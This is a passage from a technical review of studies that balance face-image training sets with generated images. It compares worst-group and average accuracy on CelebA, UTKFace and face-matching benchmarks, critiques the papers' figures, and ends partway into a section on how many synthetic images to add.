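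Adding images generated from plain prompts lowered the UTKFace classifier's accuracy by 12.3 points in the worst group and 1.2 points on average. Images made with LoRA raised average accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered accuracy in the worst group by 5.7, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the harm to that group. DreamBooth had the worst results. Its images of girls covered a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds, and the clustered version produced more variety.

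Group-DRO beat all the synthetic methods on both measures and both datasets. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by 41.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.0. If the averages are comparable, at least 4.5 of the 6.5 points of average accuracy lost with clustered DreamBooth were avoidable. A developer with the group labels would have had no reason to generate images for these two training sets.

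### Two possible averages

It is not obvious whether the averages are comparable. Basu and colleagues call the measure "average group accuracy", which suggests a plain mean over the four groups. With 47.8% in one group, that mean could not exceed 86.95%, so the 94.9% for ordinary training must be pooled accuracy. That figure also confirms that blond men were the worst group. The next smallest group, blond women, makes up about 14% of CelebA's training photographs. If the test set has a similar mix, 47.8% accuracy on blond women would have put pooled accuracy below 94%.

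The 88.4% for clustered DreamBooth is probably pooled too, because the same column holds every method's average. The drop in overall accuracy would then be 6.5 points. If the 88.4% is a plain mean instead, that subtraction compares two different quantities. Pooled accuracy could then be from about 84% to 92%, and the drop from about 3 to 10 points.

On either reading, the loss in accuracy disappears if each cell counts equally instead of in proportion to its size. Ordinary training leaves 5.1 points of pooled error, and blond men account for only about 0.5 of them. The plain mean over cells is highest if the rest of the error all falls on the largest cell, non-blond women, and even then it is only about 84.5%. For clustered DreamBooth, the lowest plain mean that fits the published figures is about 86.4%, so the mean rose by roughly 2 points or more.

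### What the real photographs add

On CelebA, a classifier trained only on clustered DreamBooth images scored 83.9% in the worst group and 88.0% on average. Refitting its last layer on real photographs added only 0.2 and 0.4 points, respectively. On UTKFace, the same refit raised worst-group accuracy from 66.9% to 76.0%, but with images generated from plain prompts, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 68.0% to 62.0%.

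On CelebA, Basu and colleagues' advantage over FFR came from the synthetic images or from the way they trained on them, not from the last-layer refit they credit. After the synthetic stage, their classifier with plain prompts had a worst-group accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 48.9% for FFR. The second stage, which used real photographs, narrowed the gap by lowering their accuracy to 76.4% and raising FFR's to 68.9%.

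A different second stage did better on CelebA. Retraining the whole network on about 5,500 real photographs, with every cell cut to the size of the smallest, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.8% and an average of 91.4%, nearly matching Group-DRO. Both versions showed the classifier blond and non-blond faces equally often in the second stage, so relaxing that balance can't explain the extra 3 points of average accuracy. The gain suggests that training the encoder only on generated faces caused part of the loss. On UTKFace, where the smallest cell has only 103 photographs, this version didn't help.

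Many developers would pool the real and synthetic images and train once. Basu and colleagues tried this in two ways with clustered DreamBooth images.

| Training | CelebA worst | CelebA average | UTKFace worst | UTKFace average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real images plus a balanced synthetic set | 48.3 | 83.2 | 74.8 | 82.5 |
| Real and synthetic images, balanced in total | 46.7 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 82.0 |
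| Synthetic first, then last layer on real | 84.1 | 88.4 | 76.0 | 83.5 |

On CelebA, pooling real and generated images left accuracy for blond men unchanged from ordinary training. The first version may have added too few images of them. If Basu and colleagues added the 3,750 filtered images per cell, blond men rose only from 0.9% to about 2.9% of the training set. That can't explain the result in the second version, which was balanced. There, the network may have learned to tell generated images from real ones and classified the real ones as it would have after ordinary training. Basu and colleagues also blame the mismatch between real and generated images.

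The averages for mixing real and synthetic images are strange, though. If they are accuracies over all test images, mixing lowered overall accuracy by 11.7 or 12.5 points and did not improve accuracy for blond men. If they are unweighted means of the group accuracies, they are close to what ordinary training could have scored on that measure, and mixing had little effect. The second reading is easier to believe, but it makes the 6.5-point drop less certain, because the 88.4% is in the same column of that table and may also be an unweighted mean.

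### When 99.9% of the photographs fit the bias

Basu and colleagues repeated the experiment with training sets in which only one image in 1,000 went against the bias. In CelebA, this made blond men and non-blond women extremely rare.

| Method | CelebA worst | CelebA average | UTKFace worst | UTKFace average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.7 | 67.3 | 31.0 | 48.9 |
| Plain prompts | 77.1 | 84.7 | 67.8 | 82.7 |
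| Clustered DreamBooth | 81.8 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 80.8 |
| Group-DRO | 27.2 | 75.2 | 30.5 | 50.3 |

Group-DRO fell behind clustered DreamBooth when the training data contained almost no photographs of the rare group. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA dropped from 88.9% to 27.2%, while clustered DreamBooth lost only 2.3 points. Like reweighting, Group-DRO can only reuse the rare photographs already in the training data.

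The training data had almost no blond men, so Basu and colleagues made them with generators trained on blond women, naming the other gender in the prompt. They made non-blond women the same way, with generators trained on non-blond men. The images took their style from CelebA, while the appearance of men and women came from Stable Diffusion's original training. The method worked less well on UTKFace. Some images meant to show girls showed boys, and others were grey or looked nothing like the dataset. There were also too few real girls for the filter to compare the images with, and plain prompts gave a better classifier.

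Adding synthetic images did not reduce overall accuracy here. On CelebA, clustered DreamBooth raised average accuracy by 18.6 points and worst-group accuracy by 50.1. Non-blond women are the largest group in ordinary CelebA, and a classifier that has seen hardly any in training misclassifies many of them. Repairing the training data therefore helps a large part of the test set as well as a small one.

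On CelebA, applying Group-DRO to a network pretrained on clustered DreamBooth images gave 64.4% accuracy in the worst group. This was far better than Group-DRO alone, but well below the 81.8% from refitting only the last layer.

### Starting from a classifier trained on real faces

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of training in *AIM-Fair*. They first trained a classifier on skewed real photographs, then corrected it with balanced images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their main test was a smile detector trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs, 90% of which showed smiling women or unsmiling men.

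They wanted the correction to change what the classifier had learned about gender without making it specialise in generated pictures. So they measured how strongly three sets of images would push each block of weights: the skewed real photographs ($g_R$), synthetic images with the same kind of skew ($g_{S1}$) and balanced synthetic images ($g_{S2}$). They then compared

$$\Delta_1=|g_R-g_{S1}|,\qquad \Delta_2=|g_{S1}-g_{S2}|.$$

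Weights with a small $\Delta_1$ react similarly to real and generated pictures, and weights with a large $\Delta_2$ react to the balance between groups. Only weights that ranked well on both measures could be changed.

The plain mean in the last column is calculated from the accuracy the paper gives for every cell. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Unsmiling women | Unsmiling men | Smiling women | Smiling men | Overall | Plain mean |
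|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 83.6 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 71.5 | 89.7 | 87.2 |
| Real and synthetic mixed | 84.4 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 73.7 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| Synthetic only | 86.8 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Real, then synthetic, all weights | 88.8 | 91.6 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 88.8 | 88.2 |
| Real, then synthetic, selected weights | 88.2 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 | 89.0 | 88.5 |

Selective correction raised accuracy in the worst cell by 12.7 points and lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. This was a much better trade-off than in the CelebA experiment on hair colour, though the task was easier. Some cells had larger losses. The recall gap narrowed from 23.8 points to about 6, but more than a quarter of that change came from a 5.1-point fall in recall for smiling women. False alarms among unsmiling men rose from 1.5% to 8.6%. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 points when all cells were weighted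 equally.

Even the direction of the change in overall accuracy depends on the baseline. In a separate comparison with other methods, Zhao and colleagues report that ordinary training reached 88.2% accuracy overall and 70.1% in the worst cell. Against that baseline, their method gained 0.8 points overall instead of losing 0.7.

The UTKFace experiment compared gender-prediction accuracy for White people and everyone else on a balanced test set. Overall accuracy fell from 88.9% to 88.3%, while accuracy for men who are not White, the lowest-scoring group, rose from 79.6% to 84.3%. Mixing the real and synthetic images in one stage raised that group's accuracy only to 82.1%, but it also raised overall accuracy to 90.3%. Mixing worked better here than in either test on smiles or hair colour, perhaps because the UTKFace training set had only 10,000 photographs, so extra images helped more.

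Refitting only the last layer on synthetic faces did not correct the smile detector enough, leaving the worst cell at 77.4%. Generated images may still work better than real ones for such a refit. In *SAGE* (2026), a last layer refitted on balanced generated images reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.5% on CelebA, compared with 69.0% for the same number of balanced real images. The paper attributes the difference to chance, because the real photographs that are kept vary when the larger groups are reduced. The comparison used small, matched numbers of images and doesn't show what happened to overall accuracy.

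More varied prompts improved accuracy considerably. When Zhao and colleagues trained a smile detector only on images from a single plain prompt per cell, its accuracy on real photographs was 71.7% overall and 43.3% in the worst cell. With 50 prompts written by GPT-4, which described details such as hair and facial features, these figures rose to 82.7% and 72.2%. Prompts that also varied head pose raised them to 86.0% and 78.5%. The cells were balanced in all three training sets, so much of the loss in accuracy with the plain prompt came from poor images.

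Newer generators still have this problem. *SynthFaces* tested Flux.2, a text-to-image model from 2025, by measuring how far each of 1,000 generated faces was from its nearest neighbour in a face-matching network. The average distance was 0.257 with a generic prompt and 0.201 when the prompts named age, race and gender, so asking for a balanced set of people produced faces that were more alike. For faces from the method in *SynthFaces*, which samples identities directly, the average distance was 0.751.

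That project also trained a general image-and-language model, LLaVA-1.5, to identify the gender, race and age of people in its balanced synthetic set. Average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 70.0%, and the average gap between groups fell from 18.3 to 15.1 points. Training on a less balanced set, Vec2Face, lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 55.9% and widened the gap. But each model was tested on the same kind of generated images it was trained on, so these results are weak evidence of performance on real photographs.

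### Overall F1 for expressions and muscle movements

None of these studies reports overall precision, recall or F1. Work on facial expressions reports F1, but the rare categories in that work are expressions rather than groups of people.

In *On Applicability of Synthetic Datasets for Facial Expression Recognition*, Azmoudeh, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2026) added synthetic faces to RAF-DB's training set, which has 4,772 happy faces and 281 fearful ones. They tested the classifiers on RAF-DB and on two other collections of real faces, FER2013 and AffectNet. The table gives accuracy followed by F1.

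| Training data | RAF-DB | FER2013 | AffectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB only | 89.6 / 83.0 | 50.8 / 41.9 | 40.2 / 35.8 |
| Plus Stable Diffusion faces | 88.3 / 80.1 | 54.4 / 45.2 | 43.5 / 39.1 |
| Plus EmoNet-Face, up to 10,000 per expression | 89.1 / 82.4 | 53.3 / 46.2 | 54.9 / 53.4 |
| Balanced with altered copies | 90.0 / 84.9 | 49.7 / 45.4 | 48.2 / 46.7 |
| Altered copies only, 10,000 per expression | 90.7 / 85.8 | 58.2 / 49.5 | 51.2 / 48.0 |

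With Stable Diffusion faces, F1 fell by 2.9 points on RAF-DB and rose by 3.3 on each of the other datasets. A developer who tested only on photographs from the original collection would have missed the gains. The F1 scores differ from accuracy, so they can't have been calculated from counts pooled over all the labels. If they are macro averages, the larger fall in F1 than in accuracy on RAF-DB means that classification worsened most for rare expressions.

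The extra images did little for fear, the expression that needed them most. They included 6,015 fearful faces, over 20 times as many as RAF-DB had, yet accuracy on AffectNet's fearful faces rose only from 9.0% to 10.6%. Accuracy on disgusted faces fell from 19.5% to 18.3%. The overall gain came mainly from surprised and neutral faces. One possible reason for the small gain on fear is that the prompt asked for an "intense and highly expressive" face, while real fear is often harder to see.

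EmoNet-Face, a published synthetic collection, looks much better on AffectNet, where it raised accuracy on fear to 41.4%. But a classifier trained on AffectNet labelled its images, so part of the gain may come from learning how AffectNet's annotators label faces.

Azmoudeh and colleagues conclude that the variety of synthetic images matters more than their number, because synthetic images outperformed flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of real photographs. The best synthetic sets did so on AffectNet, but on RAF-DB and FER2013 the altered copies gave the highest accuracy. With a stronger network, adding Stable Diffusion faces lowered F1 on AffectNet as well, from 45.0 to 40.1, and raised it only on FER2013.

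Action units describe expressions more finely, as movements of single facial muscles or small groups of them. Pereira (2025), in *Generating AUs on Faces Utilizing ChatGPT Image Generation Models*, designed a test that comes close to measuring how fairness affects overall accuracy, with F1 measured both overall and by demographic group. The test compares detectors trained on a real collection with and without 1,040 synthetic images. These images show 40 invented people, half of them women and split evenly among four ethnic groups, each with a neutral face and 25 expressions. The addition is small because it brings only ten new people per ethnic group.

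Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*. Their generator, a diffusion autoencoder, turns a photograph into a list of numbers and rebuilds the face from it, so changing the numbers edits the face. They made about 160,000 images by adding single muscle movements to photographs of neutral faces. They made about 160,000 more from invented people, split equally between men and women and among three age groups.

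Mean F1 over the 12 action units rose from about 39% to 49% on DISFA, the collection used for training. It also rose on two other collections, by 20% and 4% of its original value. Giving rare action units more weight in training, without new images, did not raise F1. When one movement was present, the original detector wrongly reported a second, absent one about 14% of the time, compared with about 6.5% for the new detector.

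Adding synthetic images did not lower overall performance here, probably because the real data were so limited. DISFA has about 45,000 images but only 32 people, and Kirchner and colleagues estimate that matching the gain would have taken about five times as much real data. Their results don't show whether the demographic balance helped. The edited photographs, which added no new people, improved F1 about as much as the balanced set of invented faces, and the researchers did not break down the scores by sex or age.

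## Separating the cost of balance from the cost of synthetic images

If a classifier's overall accuracy falls after a developer adds synthetic faces, the cause may be the new mix of groups or the quality of the images. Balancing the groups shifts the boundary between labels even when the added images are real photographs, and errors in the generated images reduce accuracy further. A better generator can reduce the loss from flawed images, but the loss from balancing depends on the mix the developer chooses.

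To separate the accuracy lost by balancing the groups from the accuracy lost by using synthetic images, a researcher would train the same network on four training sets of the same size and test each version on the same real photographs. The table lists names for the four overall scores.

| | Original mix of groups | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | $S_{RO}$ | $S_{RB}$ |
| Synthetic images | $S_{SO}$ | $S_{SB}$ |

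The loss from replacing an ordinary collection with a balanced synthetic one is then

$$S_{RO}-S_{SB}=\underbrace{(S_{RO}-S_{RB})}_{\text{balance}}+\underbrace{(S_{RB}-S_{SB})}_{\text{synthetic images}}.$$

The bottom row gives another estimate of the cost of balance, $S_{SO}-S_{SB}$. It can differ from the estimate with real photographs, for instance because the generator makes poor images of rare groups. An experiment that measures only $S_{RO}$ and $S_{SB}$ can't show how much of the loss comes from balance and how much from synthetic images.

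Most developers add synthetic images to real ones instead of replacing the real ones. The equivalent test would add real photographs of a group to one version of the training data and the same number of generated images to the other. Developers rarely have the data for this, because anyone with enough real photographs has little reason to generate more.

### Balancing real photographs

Bahiru and colleagues came closest to testing balance alone. Besides the UTKFace gender classifier described earlier, they trained one on FairFace and one on BalancedFace, a collection they assembled from FairFace, UTKFace and other public photographs to even out combinations of age, race and gender. The table gives the percentages of women and of men that each classifier labelled correctly.

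| Race | Women, FairFace | Women, BalancedFace | Men, FairFace | Men, BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79.2 | 78.5 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Black | 65.0 | 72.1 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| East Asian | 84.5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Indian | 75.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 80.7 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 71.5 |

Among women, the gap between the best-served and worst-served races fell from 19.5 points to 8.9. Of that 10.6-point drop, 7.1 points came from Black women's gain and 3.5 from East Asian women's loss.

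The losses look less serious when men are included. The BalancedFace classifier labeled Black faces "female" more often and East Asian faces "male" more often, so accuracy rose for one sex and fell for the other in each group. The average of male and female accuracy rose for four of the five races, including by 2.4 points for Black people and 1.2 for East Asians, and fell by a quarter of a point for Southeast Asians. If all ten race and gender combinations count equally, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 76.1%, still below the UTKFace classifier's 78.5%.

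Bahiru and colleagues nevertheless report slightly lower overall accuracy for BalancedFace than for either of the other collections, and they describe this as a deliberate trade-off. The comparison may be unfair because they seem to have tested the three classifiers on different images. They set aside 15% of each collection for testing and kept its mix of people. The results by age also suggest separate test sets, since only the BalancedFace classifier has scores for children under three and adults over 70. A shared test set would have produced scores for those ages for all three classifiers.

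A test with more infants is harder, because the BalancedFace classifier classified only about 68% of them correctly. If infants made up a tenth of its test and it classified 76% of everyone else correctly, including the infants would lower its overall accuracy by 0.8 points. A small difference between the three overall accuracies could therefore come entirely from differences between the tests.

The training sets also differ in more than balance. BalancedFace draws on more sources, and the paper is inconsistent about what else changed. The abstract says that all the images are real and unedited, but a later passage mentions augmentation. One section describes a training method with added fairness penalties, but the experiments section describes ordinary training. All three classifiers also used a frozen encoder trained on general photographs, which may explain why their accuracy was so low.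 The results are good evidence that a different mix of real faces can narrow a gap, but weak evidence about the effect on overall accuracy.

### Adding real faces of a missing group

Research on identity matching offers more direct comparisons. A matching system reports a match when two photographs are similar enough. It makes a *false match* when it mistakes two people for one, and a *miss* when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Matching systems don't assign labels, so the results can't show how much accuracy a classifier loses when its boundary moves, but they can show what happens when a network is trained on different people or on generated ones.

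Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, started with photographs of people from one racial group and added photographs of people from another, a few people at a time. They repeated this with three collections and three kinds of network. Adding people from any group improved accuracy for every group. Adding people from the worst-served group helped that group most and narrowed the accuracy gaps between groups. The gaps widened when people from the best-served group were added, even if that group had been missing from the training data.

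No group lost accuracy in these experiments, but the training set grew at every step. The results therefore show that adding real faces can help every group, but not that a fixed number of photographs can be redistributed without reducing any group's accuracy. Hong and colleagues also started from a single group to isolate the effect, which they note developers wouldn't normally do.

When the total number of training images is fixed, giving each group an equal share isn't necessarily fairest. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gwilliam and colleagues in which a racially balanced training set gave the same overall accuracy as another mix, but accuracy varied more between groups. They also cite work by Albiero and colleagues in which equal numbers of men and women reduced the accuracy gap, but another ratio reduced it further. Some groups may need more photographs than others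 to reach the same accuracy, in which case a developer who uses equal numbers may lose some fairness without gaining overall accuracy.

### Real and synthetic faces in both mixes

Fournier-Montgieux, Soumm and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Analysis and Demographically Balanced Face Generation for Fairer Face Verification*, came close to filling in all four entries of the table. They trained the same kind of network on several collections, each with about 10,000 people and 50 pictures of each person. Two collections contain real photographs: CASIA-WebFace, which shows celebrities and is racially unbalanced, and BUPT, which is balanced by race. The synthetic faces came from DCFace, a diffusion-based generator that gives an invented person the pose and style of a real photograph. One version used DCFace's ordinary output. For the others, they chose the invented people so that every combination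 of race and sex was equally common, and in one of these they also varied age and pose.

The table gives accuracy on three test collections, RFW, FAVCI2D and BFW, followed by the equalized-odds gap between groups defined by race and sex. A smaller gap means fairer results.

| Training set | RFW | FAVCI2D | BFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, unbalanced | 85.1 / 22.0 | 81.1 / 28.5 | 90.3 / 14.9 |
| Real, balanced by race | 89.5 / 11.9 | 81.8 / 14.4 | 92.6 / 12.5 |
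| Synthetic, unbalanced | 75.6 / 32.7 | 71.6 / 18.9 | 85.0 / 21.5 |
| Synthetic, balanced by race and sex | 76.4 / 13.7 | 72.4 / 15.6 | 85.7 / 13.8 |
| Synthetic, also balanced by age and pose | 77.3 / 14.6 | 72.7 / 14.9 | 86.1 / 13.5 |

Balance did not lower accuracy in any of these comparisons. With real photographs, training on the balanced collection gave accuracy 0.7 to 4.4 points higher than training on the unbalanced one. With synthetic faces, balancing race and sex raised accuracy by 0.7 or 0.8 points and reduced the gap on every test. Adding balance in age and pose raised accuracy a little more.

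By contrast, replacing real faces with synthetic ones in unbalanced training sets lowered accuracy by 9.5 points on RFW and FAVCI2D and by 5.3 on BFW. In balanced sets, accuracy fell by 12.2 points on RFW, 9.1 on FAVCI2D and 6.5 on BFW. Yet the gaps between groups in the best synthetic version were only 0.5 to 2.7 points wider than with balanced real photographs. In this experiment, the flaws in the images reduced accuracy far more than fairness.

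The synthetic comparison is the cleaner test of balance because the same generator made both sets. CASIA-WebFace and BUPT show different people and come from different sources, so some of the 4.4-point difference on RFW may be unrelated to race. RFW and BFW are themselves racially balanced, which favours a balanced training set. The gain from balancing real photographs was smallest on FAVCI2D, where most people are White.

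Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues also tried to balance race and sex without adding new faces. Showing the network images of rare groups in CASIA-WebFace more often lowered accuracy on RFW by 5.2 points and reduced the gap from 22.0 to 18.8. Giving errors on those groups more weight lowered accuracy by 11.1 points and didn't reduce the gap. With the unbalanced synthetic set, showing rare groups more often lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and widened the gap. Generating new people from those groups raised accuracy and narrowed the gap.

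All these methods aim at the same balance, so the difference must come from how they achieve it. Showing the network the same few people repeatedly teaches it little about how to tell other members of the group apart. So when a developer reweights real photographs to estimate how much accuracy is lost by balancing the data, part of the measured loss may come from having too few faces in the rare group, which more photographs could remedy.

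Balancing the synthetic set reduced the racial difference in false match rates but did not remove it. A model trained on ordinary DCFace faces had a false match rate on RFW 35 points higher for African people than for Caucasian people, after adjustment for sex, age and pose. Repeating images of rare groups reduced the difference to 22 points, and generating a balanced set reduced it to 12. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues found that African people remained at a disadvantage with every method they tested.

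### A comparison that gave the opposite result

In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024) used some of the same collections and found almost the opposite. They balanced each synthetic collection by generating more people from its rarer racial groups. They trained networks on real faces, synthetic faces or equal numbers of both, and tested them on RFW, which has separate sets of photographs of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian people.

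In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of accuracy across those four groups. The last column is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest, both calculated from the published accuracies. GAN-Control and IDiff-Face are face generators, like DCFace.

| Training set | People | Mean accuracy | Spread | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, unbalanced (CASIA-WebFace) | 10,000 | 89.3 | 2.9 | 2.26 |
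| Real, balanced (BUPT) | 10,000 | 76.8 | 2.7 | 1.32 |
| Half BUPT, half balanced GAN-Control | 10,000 | 76.6 | 2.4 | 1.33 |
| Half BUPT, half balanced DCFace | 10,000 | 82.1 | 3.1 | 1.57 |
| Half BUPT, half balanced IDiff-Face | 10,000 | 82.8 | 2.3 | 1.45 |
| BUPT only | 5,000 | 72.4 | 2.8 | 1.30 |
| Balanced IDiff-Face only | 5,000 | 77.0 | 3.3 | 1.49 |

Taken literally, these figures suggest that balancing real photographs lowers accuracy by 12.5 points, and that replacing half of the balanced photographs with IDiff-Face images raises it by 6 points. But Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues' network scored 89.5% on RFW after training on about the same number of people from BUPT, nearly 13 points more than Atzori and colleagues' network. The two networks' scores were much closer after training on CASIA-WebFace, at 85.1% and 89.3%.

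The race mix was the same in both BUPT training sets, so it can't explain a 13-point difference. An unlucky sample of people probably isn't the reason either, because ten random draws of 5,000 people averaged 72.7%. The image preparation or training may have been poorly suited to BUPT. Until someone finds the reason, the 12.5 points are not a reliable estimate of the accuracy lost by balancing the training data.

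The low BUPT score also makes the synthetic images look better than they may be. Adding these images to BUPT brought in outside information too, because the generators had learned from other real data. DCFace was trained partly on CASIA-WebFace, and IDiff-Face used identity information from an existing matching system.

The mixed sets are still a useful test of adding synthetic faces. Adding 5,000 synthetic people from any of the three generators to 5,000 real people raised accuracy for all four groups. Jain and colleagues, who trained first on GAN faces and then on real ones, also found gains for every group. Synthetic faces can evidently help when added to real ones, even if they are a poor replacement for them, so a developer who keeps all the real photographs shouldn't expect the large losses in Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues' experiment.

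Whether the additions made the system fairer depends on the measure. The half-and-half set with IDiff-Face had less spread than balanced real photographs, but a higher error ratio. Atzori and colleagues conclude that balanced synthetic data had little effect on fairness and often made it worse. They too define a ratio of error rates, but their published values match ratios of accuracies. For CASIA-WebFace, they report 1.08, while the error rates give 2.26, so the published values don't show how much more often the network failed on the worst-served group.

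### Equal results that are worse for everyone

Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues tested newer generators in *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data* (2025). They prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 for 200 people in each of 56 combinations of age, race and sex, then used other models to make more pictures of each person. They compared networks trained on these balanced sets with one trained on about 10,000 real people from the WebFace collection. They applied a single threshold to every group, chosen for the best overall accuracy on RFW.

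| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace, real | 81.8 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 3.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, several methods for extra pictures | 74.6 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion, 24 pictures per person | 78.2 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 1.5 |
| Flux, 24 pictures per person | 76.3 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 1.5 |

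Korshunov and colleagues take the smaller spread as a sign that balanced synthetic data can reduce bias, but accuracy was lower for every group than with real photographs. In the most even version, it fell by 7.2 points for African faces and 12.9 for Caucasian ones. The gap narrowed because the group that started with the highest accuracy lost the most. With 24 Stable Diffusion pictures per person, accuracy for African faces fell by only 3.6 points.

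Balance may not be the main reason for the small spread in accuracy between groups. The prompts asked for White, Black, East Asian and Latino people but not Indian people, yet accuracy on Indian faces was close to that on the other groups. If balance were the main reason, we would expect noticeably lower accuracy on the group left out of training. Perhaps the generated faces limited accuracy for everyone, leaving less room for groups to differ. The experiment included neither a balanced set of real photographs nor an unbalanced set from the same generator, so it can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of synthetic images.

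The generated people also resembled one another more than the real people did, and Korshunov and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for a network to learn to tell faces apart. The people Flux generated were the most alike. Flux's pictures often looked like professional portraits, while Stable Diffusion's looked more like everyday photographs, which may be why Stable Diffusion worked better on RFW.

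On IJB-B, a harder collection, the network trained on WebFace recognised 86.5% of matching faces when allowed only one false match in 10,000 comparisons. With 24 Stable Diffusion pictures per person, the figure was 19.6%, even though this version had the best combination of mean accuracy and spread of all the synthetic sets on RFW. Reducing the number of pictures to 16 raised it to 64.9%. Training on real photographs from CASIA-WebFace also gave a poor result, 13.6%. Korshunov and colleagues therefore recommend testing both fairness and performance on difficult images before choosing a training set.

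The matching experiment in *SynthFaces* has a similar problem. It compared a network trained on 500,000 balanced synthetic images with two networks trained on other synthetic collections, Vec2Face and HyperFace. It measured fairness by dividing the highest miss rate of any racial group by the overall miss rate, with the false match rate fixed at 0.1%. A value of 1 means that no group's miss rate is above the overall rate.

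| Training set | Mean accuracy over five tests | Mean racial error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | 76.4% | 1.097 |
| HyperFace | 88.4% | 1.280 |
| Vec2Face | 93.5% | 1.531 |

The ratio was 1.531 for Vec2Face and 1.097 for the balanced network, which is a 28% reduction, not the 40% the paper reports. The balanced network was also 17.1 points less accurate, and low accuracy alone can push this ratio towards 1. No group can miss more than 100% of its matches, so if the overall miss rate is $m$, the ratio can't exceed $1/m$. A system that missed 90% of all matches could have a ratio of at most 1.11, however unfair it was.

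The balanced network was 67.9% accurate on CPLFW, one of the five tests, which limits how high its ratio could be. If half of the pairs match, as is usual in this kind of test, and 67.9% is the accuracy at the best threshold, the miss rate and false match rate must add up to at least 64.2 points at every threshold. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the network therefore misses at least 64.1% of matches, and the ratio can't exceed 1.56. The true miss rate is probably much higher at such a strict threshold, which would lower the limit further. Vec2Face was 87.7% accurate on CPLFW, so by the same calculation its limit is about 4.1. The published ratios were 1.003 for the balanced network and 1.397 for Vec2Face, and some of that difference may reflect how often the balanced network failed.

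The 17.1-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of balance on accuracy, because the networks also differed in size and their training sets differed in the number and style of images. The main text suggests that balanced training may reduce overall accuracy. A note in the appendix instead attributes the lower score to an earlier stage of training, in which case more training might close some of the gap. The experiment also doesn't show how the synthetic images affected accuracy, because it had no network trained on real photographs for comparison.

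### Whether gaps disappear at high accuracy

If better data and networks made results nearly perfect for every group, there would be little need to give up overall accuracy for fairness. In Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?*, Xiaoming Liu, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, argues that matching systems have largely reached this point. He says that at 99.9% overall accuracy, there is almost no difference between groups.

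For accuracy, this is close to a mathematical necessity. With four groups of equal size and a mean accuracy of 99.9%, no group can be below 99.6%. But a small difference in accuracy can still mean a large difference in how often people experience errors.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares false match rates across demographic groups, using pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. NIST attributes many missed matches to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. But false match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, and NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible cause.

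*Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, June 2026), gives one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35. The rate was 1 in 24,000 for pairs of men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 for Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana. Accuracy on these comparisons was about 99.996% for Poland and 99.935% for Ghana, a difference of only 0.06 percentage points, but the Ghanaian men were about 15 times as likely to be mistaken for one another. Liu's claim and the claim that a large disparity remains are both true of this algorithm, depending on which figure is used.

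The error ratio matters more when a system searches a database, because each search makes many comparisons. If a search makes $N$ independent comparisons, each with false match rate $p$, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

In a search of 1,000 men from the person's own country, the rates above would give a false alarm rate of about 4% for Poland and 48% for Ghana. This assumes that the threshold stays the same, and it doesn't fit every search algorithm, as NIST points out. But NIST's direct measurements of searches also show large differences. In one example, Grother reports a false alarm rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men, so even the absolute gap can be substantial in searches, here about 6 percentage points.

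A gender or hair-colour classifier usually makes one decision per photograph, so its errors don't accumulate in this way. Liu's argument might apply to such a classifier if it were accurate enough and its groups were similar in size, but the argument fails when a group is very rare. A hair-colour classifier could mislabel 20 of the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, an error rate of 11%, and still score 99.9% overall.

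## How many images to add, and for which groups

Each synthetic image changes the mix of groups and labels in the training data and adds some generator error. The accuracy lost to balancing and the accuracy lost to imperfect images therefore both depend on how many images a developer adds for each combination of group and label. Full balancing follows a simple rule, adding images until every combination has the same number, but this is best only when every combination should count equally and the generated images are nearly as good as photographs.

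### Why equal numbers are not always best

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, studied a simpler case with one common class and one rare class. Suppose the developer has $n_0$ real examples of the common class and $n_1$ of the rare one, and wants the common class to carry a share $\rho$ of the weight in training. With perfect synthetic examples, the number to add to the rare class is

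$$m=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,n_0-n_1.$$

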